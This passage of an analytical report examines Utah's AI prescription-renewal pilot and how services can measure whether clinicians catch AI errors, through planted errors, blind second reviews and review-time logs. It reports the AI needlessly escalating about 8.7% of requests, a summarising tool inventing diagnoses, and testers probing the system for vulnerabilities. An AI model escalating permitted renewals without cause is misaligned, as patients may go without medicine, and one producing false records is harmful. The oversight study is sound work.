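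Without prior review, about 6.5% of all requests (0.72 × 0.09) would have gone to the pharmacy without information that the reviewing physician wanted. Few of those patients would necessarily have been harmed. A missing blood test often comes back normal once it is done, and a doctor who asks for one might still renew the drug while waiting for the result. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed these cases and did not think the extra information was necessary in most of them. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the AI's renewals, so both had doubts about roughly 2% of all requests.

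But the 6.5% isn't an upper limit on wrong renewals either, because it leaves out any mistake the reviewer failed to notice. The second opinion couldn't catch those mistakes, because the second physician looked only at renewals the first had questioned. It could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also examined the 91% that the first ones accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those.

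About 8.7% of requests were escalated needlessly, and a patient may run out of medicine while waiting for a physician. Utah officials said that overcaution was welcome in a new system and that they were not rushing to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the agreement rate from the first five months will no longer describe the system in use.

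### What physicians' agreement can show

The figures suggest that the AI can distinguish straightforward requests from doubtful ones. If physicians would have renewed every request where they called the AI overly cautious, they favoured renewal in about 74% of all requests. A system that approved everything would then have matched them at that rate, well below the AI's 91%.

It is harder to say how much of the 91% reflects independent judgement. The physicians review a decision the AI has already made, so they are exposed to the same anchoring as the clinician in the NHS study. They also work for Doctronic, and the state will use their rate of agreement, among other measures, to decide whether the company still needs them to approve renewals in advance. This gives even an honest physician a slight reason not to object when unsure whether a blood test is overdue.

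A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped the drug, both the AI and the physician would approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This would be more reassuring if the reviewers had judged the same cases separately, without seeing the AI's answer. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It also raised concerns about automation bias and asked for independently validated evidence before any move to autonomous renewal.

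The state has started an independent evaluation, including outside validation of Doctronic's data, but does not appear to have published any results. That validation might only confirm that the company counted correctly. Outside physicians would need to judge each case blind, from the patient's full medical record, to find out whether the renewals were right. The state could also test the system with invented patients who have known problems.

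Other safety information is similarly limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic itself rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

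### The board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. It warned that without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

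The state refused the next day. It said that medical professionals had vetted the pilot beforehand, the AI must ask about the same things a doctor would, and a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely "at the standard of care". This is a reasonable answer to a demand for immediate suspension. But it relies on physician approval, which the agreement is designed to remove, so it doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three.

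The board and the state also disagree about what an ordinary renewal involves. The board describes a careful reassessment. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, describes clinicians who cover for colleagues and work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and telehealth doctors who have never seen the patient's records. The office concedes that there are limited precise national data on how carefully clinicians check renewals. If most renewals are just a quick signature, the AI's questions might be an improvement, and a trial comparing the AI with ordinary practice could show this.

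### Access to the patient's records

The memorandum is mainly about whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before renewing any prescription. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but a full record may also show falling kidney function, a new diagnosis, or a hospital letter stopping a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. The state accepts that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

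It nevertheless decided against a strict requirement, because many adults without a primary care provider could lose access to the service. About 22% of adults in Utah have no such provider, by one estimate it cites. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

Two of the state's arguments for this are weak. The first is that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes that patients on the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms,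 from the list. The second argument is that physicians approve every renewal in phase one, but they will stop doing so in phase two.

The stronger argument is that lapsed prescriptions also harm patients. Someone who runs out of apixaban loses its protection against stroke, and physician reviewers won't record that as an AI error. The state cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Expired prescriptions could account for only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. Utah pharmacists can already give many patients an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without a prescriber's approval.

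People without a regular doctor probably benefit, but the benefit is probably small for people whose clinic would have renewed the prescription the same week. In its three-month update, Utah said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

The memorandum also covers liability if a renewal injures someone. Utah has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed that the company delete the denial and stop applying the cap to renewals.

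### The pilot in December 2026

The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. The state doesn't appear to have announced an extension, but the pilot has probably continued. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in early November that the state had kept the pilot and dropped two drugs from the list. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, describes physicians as still approving every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. So after ten months, either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state had kept prior review in place for longer than the agreement required.

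Utah has approved other companies on partly stricter terms. Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can move to retrospective review only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and it misses no case that should have gone straight to a physician. Doctronic's 91% would fall below the 95% threshold, but its 97% after a second opinion would meet it, so the result would depend on which figure the state counts. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee Nolla's weekly retrospective reviews.

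According to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*, August AI, which will also renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, must eventually have physicians check at least 5% of renewals in each class of medicine. Checking every class keeps common drugs from making up almost the entire sample. A third company, Legion Health, has permission to renew some psychiatric medicines.

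No other state appears to have approved a comparable renewal pilot by early December 2026. Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and in Wyoming, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Arizona, Delaware and Texas already have programmes that can relax rules for new technology, but the health law firm Hooper Lundy says it is still unsettled who would oversee clinical AI there. Federal regulators may not block such pilots, since the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

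## Calculating and measuring the harm that reaches patients

The figures from Utah show how often physicians agreed with an AI. To estimate how many patients a system will harm, a service instead needs to know how often the AI makes harmful errors and what share of those errors its clinicians stop. The calculation is simple, but measuring the share that clinicians stop takes planning, because an error that nobody catches usually doesn't appear in a service's ordinary statistics.

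### The formula

At any one level of severity, residual harm is the number of reviews, times the rate of harmful errors, times the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. Adding up the levels gives the total:

Residual harm = N × Σ hₛ × (1 − cₛ)

N is the number of reviews, hₛ is the rate at which the AI makes errors of severity s, and cₛ is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If 4% of 1,000 reviews involve a harmful error and reviewers catch 75% of those errors, ten harmful errors get through.

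A plain total gives a severe error the same weight as a mild one. A service should report each severity level separately, or decide how many moderate harms it would accept to avoid one severe harm. Errors of omission need a separate calculation that replaces the catch rate with the share of missing actions the pharmacist adds unprompted.

The formula so far counts only what the AI gets wrong. To decide whether to use it, a practice also has to count the harm that its correct advice prevents, which depends on how often clinicians follow that advice:

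Net harm = N × Σ [hₛ × (1 − cₛ) − bₛ × (1 − rₛ)]

Here bₛ is the harm of severity s per review that correct advice would prevent if clinicians always followed it, and rₛ is the share of that advice they reject. A negative result means the AI prevents more harm than it causes. Rejected correct advice already reduces the benefit, so adding it as a harm would count it twice.

The size of b depends on what would have happened without the AI. If the patient would have had no review, every real problem the AI finds counts as a benefit. If a pharmacist would have done the review anyway, b includes only those the pharmacist would have missed.

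### A worked example from the NHS study

In the study by Normand and colleagues, 12 of 277 patients received advice that could have led to moderate or severe harm. That is 4.3% (95% interval about 2.5% to 7.4%), or 43 per 1,000 reviews. This assumes that each patient has one harm grade, as the published percentages suggest.

No study reports a matching catch rate, so the table instead uses three rates from the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Each is the share of physicians who kept a correct answer when the AI gave a wrong one.

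| Catch rate | Situation in the dermatology experiment | Harmful errors that get through per 1,000 reviews | Range if the harm rate is 2.5% to 7.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.0% | No citation seemed to support the AI | 3.5 | 2 to 6 |
| 64.6% | All cases | 15 | 9 to 26 |
| 34.8% | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | 28 | 16 to 48 |

This calculation illustrates how much the catch rate matters but is not a forecast for any practice. The NHS sample over-represents difficult patients, and the catch rates come from multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Those rates exclude physicians who were wrong to begin with. The 34% rate that includes them would leave about 29 harmful errors per 1,000 reviews. The results also count bad recommendations that get through, some of which would not harm the patient.

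Even so, the table suggests that a service would probably narrow the estimate more by measuring how well its pharmacists check AI outputs than by grading another few hundred of them. Moving from the best catch rate to the worst multiplies the estimate by eight, while the statistical uncertainty in the harm rate covers only a threefold range.

An overall catch rate could still mislead. Suppose pharmacists stop 90% of the errors that the NHS grader called harmless or mild, but only 35% of the moderate and severe ones. They would stop about 86% of all errors, because most errors are minor. Applying that 86% to the moderate and severe errors would give an estimate of about six getting through per 1,000 reviews, when the true number would be 28.

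### Five times as many reviews

Managers may use AI to increase the number of reviews. Suppose a team that reviewed 1,000 patients a year now reviews 5,000 with the same staff, and its catch rate falls from 92.0% to 64.6% because each patient gets less time. The AI then makes about 217 harmful errors a year instead of 43, and the team misses about 77 of them instead of 3.5.

That is a 22-fold increase. Volume accounts for a factor of five, and the lower catch rate for a factor of more than four. If the team could keep its catch rate at 92.0%, only about 17 harmful errors would get through. Nobody has measured how far the rate would fall in medication review, but one respondent to the Nebraska survey reported in *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* could not recall any recent error that had reached a patient, and credited a workload that was now manageable. Most of the errors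 this pharmacist did remember had happened under "horrendous workloads". (People can only remember the errors that somebody noticed.)

Some of the other 4,000 patients would also benefit. In the NHS sample, 71 of the 277 patients had a real problem for which the AI gave fully correct advice, a rate that implies about 1,025 such patients among the 4,000. The dermatology physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong. If pharmacists did the same, they would fix the problems of about 660 people. Others would gain something from partly correct advice.

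To compare the two sides, the team would need to know how many of those 660 problems would otherwise have caused moderate or severe harm. The expansion adds about 73 harmful errors, so it breaks even if roughly one in nine of the problems would have done so. The team can't use the NHS harm grades to estimate this share, because they don't cover untreated problems. A missing anti-clotting drug is much more dangerous than a missing blood test, which may rarely lead to serious harm within a year.

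The extra patients may also differ from the first 1,000. A practice that starts with its frailest patients will move on to healthier ones. Normand and colleagues estimate that 41.5% of ordinary adults have a medication problem that needs action, compared with 74.4% of their sample. At the lower rate, about 1,660 of the extra 4,000 patients would have a problem, rather than nearly 3,000. The AI would probably also make fewer harmful errors in these patients, so it isn't obvious whether the balance of benefit and harm would improve or worsen.

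### How often pharmacists intercept prescribing errors

Hospital pharmacists have long caught doctors' mistakes, so their record seems a natural source for a catch rate. *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees*, published by the GMC, the regulator of British doctors, summarises a check of 124,260 medication orders in 19 hospitals. The check found errors in 11,077 orders (8.9%), and staff intercepted almost all of these errors before they reached patients.

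"Almost all" refers only to errors that pharmacists found, so it does not mean that they catch close to 100% of errors. AHRQ PSNet (2015), an American government website on patient safety, describes what appears to be the same data and explains that pharmacists reviewed the orders and recorded the mistakes. An order that a pharmacist wrongly passed would have counted as correct. The result therefore shows that hospitals usually act on an error once a pharmacist spots it, but does not show how many errors pharmacists miss.

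Counts of interceptions have the same weakness. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* reports that pharmacists at a Chinese women and children's hospital stopped more than 500 errors in three months, 76 of them severe. The hospital's error rate was 0.34%, far below the British 8.9%. Electronic prescribing probably explains part of the gap, since the software rejects prescriptions with missing details. But a hospital whose pharmacists overlooked most errors would also report a low rate.

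In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese pharmacy unit that prepares intravenous drugs rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. This is quite close to the situation of a pharmacist who checks an AI's work. Under the unit's usual way of working, they found 94 improper prescriptions among 39,798 (0.24%). Under a new one, they found 400 among 39,810 (1.00%). If the two batches contained about the same number of improper prescriptions, the usual check caught at most a quarter of them, though nobody knows how many the new check also missed.

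Another solution is to measure the errors that remain. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* followed a surgical intensive care unit before and after clinical pharmacists became involved. Prescribing errors fell from 14.1% of monitored medicines to 5.1% in one later phase and 3.3% in another, and potentially severe errors fell from 9.9% to 3.1% and then 1.8%. The most common error was failing to prescribe a drug that the patient needed. Recorded cases of this error fell from 361 to 126 and then 82, even though slightly more medicines were monitored each time. This is encouraging for cases like the missing folic acid.

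Those reductions of about two-thirds to four-fifths are not catch rates either. Errors also became less common as the first pharmacist phase went on, so the doctors may have learned to make fewer. These pharmacists could also discuss an order with the doctor who wrote it, but a pharmacist who doubts an AI's recommendation has no such colleague to ask.

### Two pharmacists with the same acceptance rate

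The acceptance rate doesn't measure how carefully clinicians review AI recommendations, though a service may be tempted to use it that way because software that records every "approve" and "reject" produces it at no extra cost. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. One pharmacist reads carefully, accepts all the correct advice and rejects half of the wrong advice. Another approves 95% of recommendations without reading them. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%.

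| Per 1,000 recommendations | Careful pharmacist | Careless pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 900) | 900 | 855 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | 50 | 95 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 5% |

The acceptance rate depends on how often the AI is right, how often pharmacists follow correct advice and how often they miss errors. A rise from 90% to 95% could mean that the developer has improved the model or that pharmacists have stopped reading the recommendations carefully. To tell which, somebody has to establish which recommendations were right.

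### Planting known errors

The most direct method is to plant known errors among real recommendations and count how many the pharmacist stops. The software would have to block any order based on a planted error and reveal the error to the pharmacist as soon as she had decided, so that no patient received the wrong treatment.

Biro and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulation with 20 American primary care physicians. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians saw 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.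 Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, so asking staff whether they trust a tool can't replace testing whether they catch its errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that these physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This counts against the expectation that omissions are harder to catch, but four errors are too few to settle this. The paper also cites higher rates from other tasks. Clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions in one study, and radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in another.

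A service needs far more than four planted errors to measure its catch rate precisely. If the true rate is 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 246 errors (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²), or about 62 for ten points. The service needs this many for each category it measures, so separate rates for severe and mild errors would take two sets. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so the true margin will be larger if the 246 errors go to five pharmacists who differ widely in skill.

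A practice that did 20 reviews a week and planted an error in one of them would need nearly five years to reach 246 planted errors. Fifty such practices could reach that number in five weeks, so the maker or a regional NHS body should run the test. The result would be an average across practices, and a single practice might be much better or worse.

The choice of errors is just as important. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in scientific papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them immediately, and making harder ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A service that planted only tenfold overdoses would likewise make its review look better than it is. Recommendations that a clinician has already confirmed as wrong, such as the verapamil advice, would make better test material because a model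 actually produced them.

Clinicians should also check that the planted errors matter. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined a sample of errors that AI models had inserted into medical answers. They judged that 80.3% of the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers, with stronger agreement on some types of error, including wrong doses.

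Omissions are hard to plant. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that 44% of attempts to remove a fact completely from a clinical note failed a later check. In a medication review, someone might delete the folic acid warning from the AI's list but forget to remove the problem from the AI's summary.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If a model makes harmful errors in 2% of reviews and a service plants them in another 5%, pharmacists will see more than three times as many as before, and may stay more alert. That helps while the planting continues, but if the service stops after one round, the catch rate may drop without anyone knowing.

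### Second reviews and review times

Planted errors show how well pharmacists catch the mistakes that somebody thought of. To find the others, a service can have a second pharmacist review a random sample of patients from the full record, without seeing the AI's advice or the first pharmacist's decision. A panel compares the two plans and, where they differ, decides which was right. The share of confirmed AI errors that the first pharmacist stopped estimates the catch rate. Unlike planted errors, this comparison also shows how much correct advice the first pharmacist rejected.

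The estimate will be too high if both pharmacists tend to miss the same errors. The method is also slow, because reviewing 200 patients at up to 30 minutes each could take as much as 100 hours. If harmful errors got through in 15 of every 1,000 reviews, a sample of 200 would include only three on average, and about one such sample in 20 would include none. Sampling high-risk drugs more heavily and adjusting the estimate afterwards would be more efficient.

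Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors by clinical AI systems. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm. Such scores tend to be low when most cases belong in one category, which may have been true here. Still, a single second reviewer is clearly an unreliable standard, so a service should use at least two, with a third to settle disagreements.

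An AI could do the second review much more cheaply, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that standard AI judges were nearly useless at spotting omissions in clinical notes. They did better when they first listed the facts a note should contain and then checked for each one. Even then, the best method found only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

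The measured error rate can also depend on who or what checks for errors. In another study that the paper cites, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If a service switched from clinician reviewers to software halfway through the year, its measured error rate could therefore roughly quadruple even if nothing had changed for patients.

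Review time is the easiest thing to record. Software can log how long the pharmacist spent on each recommendation and whether she opened the hospital letters. If she approves five changes in eight seconds, she can't have read them properly. A long review is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the phone about another patient. Review times are more useful if the service also plants errors, because it can then check whether the missed ones cluster in short reviews. Setting a minimum time would probably just teach people to wait before they click.

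### When a reviewer lets an error through

In one NHS case, a reviewer noticed an AI's mistake, but it still reached the patient. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis. Annie, an AI tool that summarises incoming documents for GP practices, had produced a summary that falsely listed type 2 diabetes, probable heart disease and a set of medicines with doses. The summary also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

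The practice required a person to review every document. An NHS representative told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the mistake, become distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called it a one-off human error. Another NHS employee thought such slips were fairly inevitable if an AI produced completely inaccurate summaries.

The man came to little harm because a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day. The false entry could have done more damage if an AI medication reviewer had read it first, because the AI might have recommended diabetes treatment and cited the record as evidence. The staff member who reviewed the entry would have passed a planted-error test where staff only had to point out mistakes, so a catch rate has to count errors stopped rather than errors noticed.

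Patients have caught other errors. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from England's patient watchdog Healthwatch, collected 44 stories about AI scribes, which listen to appointments and write the notes. Several patients had noticed mistakes that a health professional had missed. One recognised a wrong diagnosis in a summary because they also worked in health care. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, and another that recorded advice to continue Prozac that the doctor had never given.

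People chose whether to send in these stories, so the stories can't show how common the errors are. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes. The stories are more useful as a source of realistic errors to plant.

Official incident reports will miss many cases too. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects these reports in Pennsylvania, warns that when a clinician follows a wrong AI recommendation, the mistake may go unnoticed until much later. It asks hospitals to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the report and to name the software, so that analysts can find these events. A pharmacist who stopped verapamil on an AI's advice might otherwise report only that a patient came into hospital with a fast heart rate.

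A service can learn more from its records if it notes the stage at which each error was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies using AI in their own research log how severe each defect was and whether it was found during review, after review but before use, or after use. In a medication service, the two later stages would be the pharmacy counter and the patient's home. If a practice logged 40 wrong recommendations stopped at review, eight at the counter and two after the patient had taken the drug, its catch rate would be at most 80%, because any errors that nobody found would lower it.
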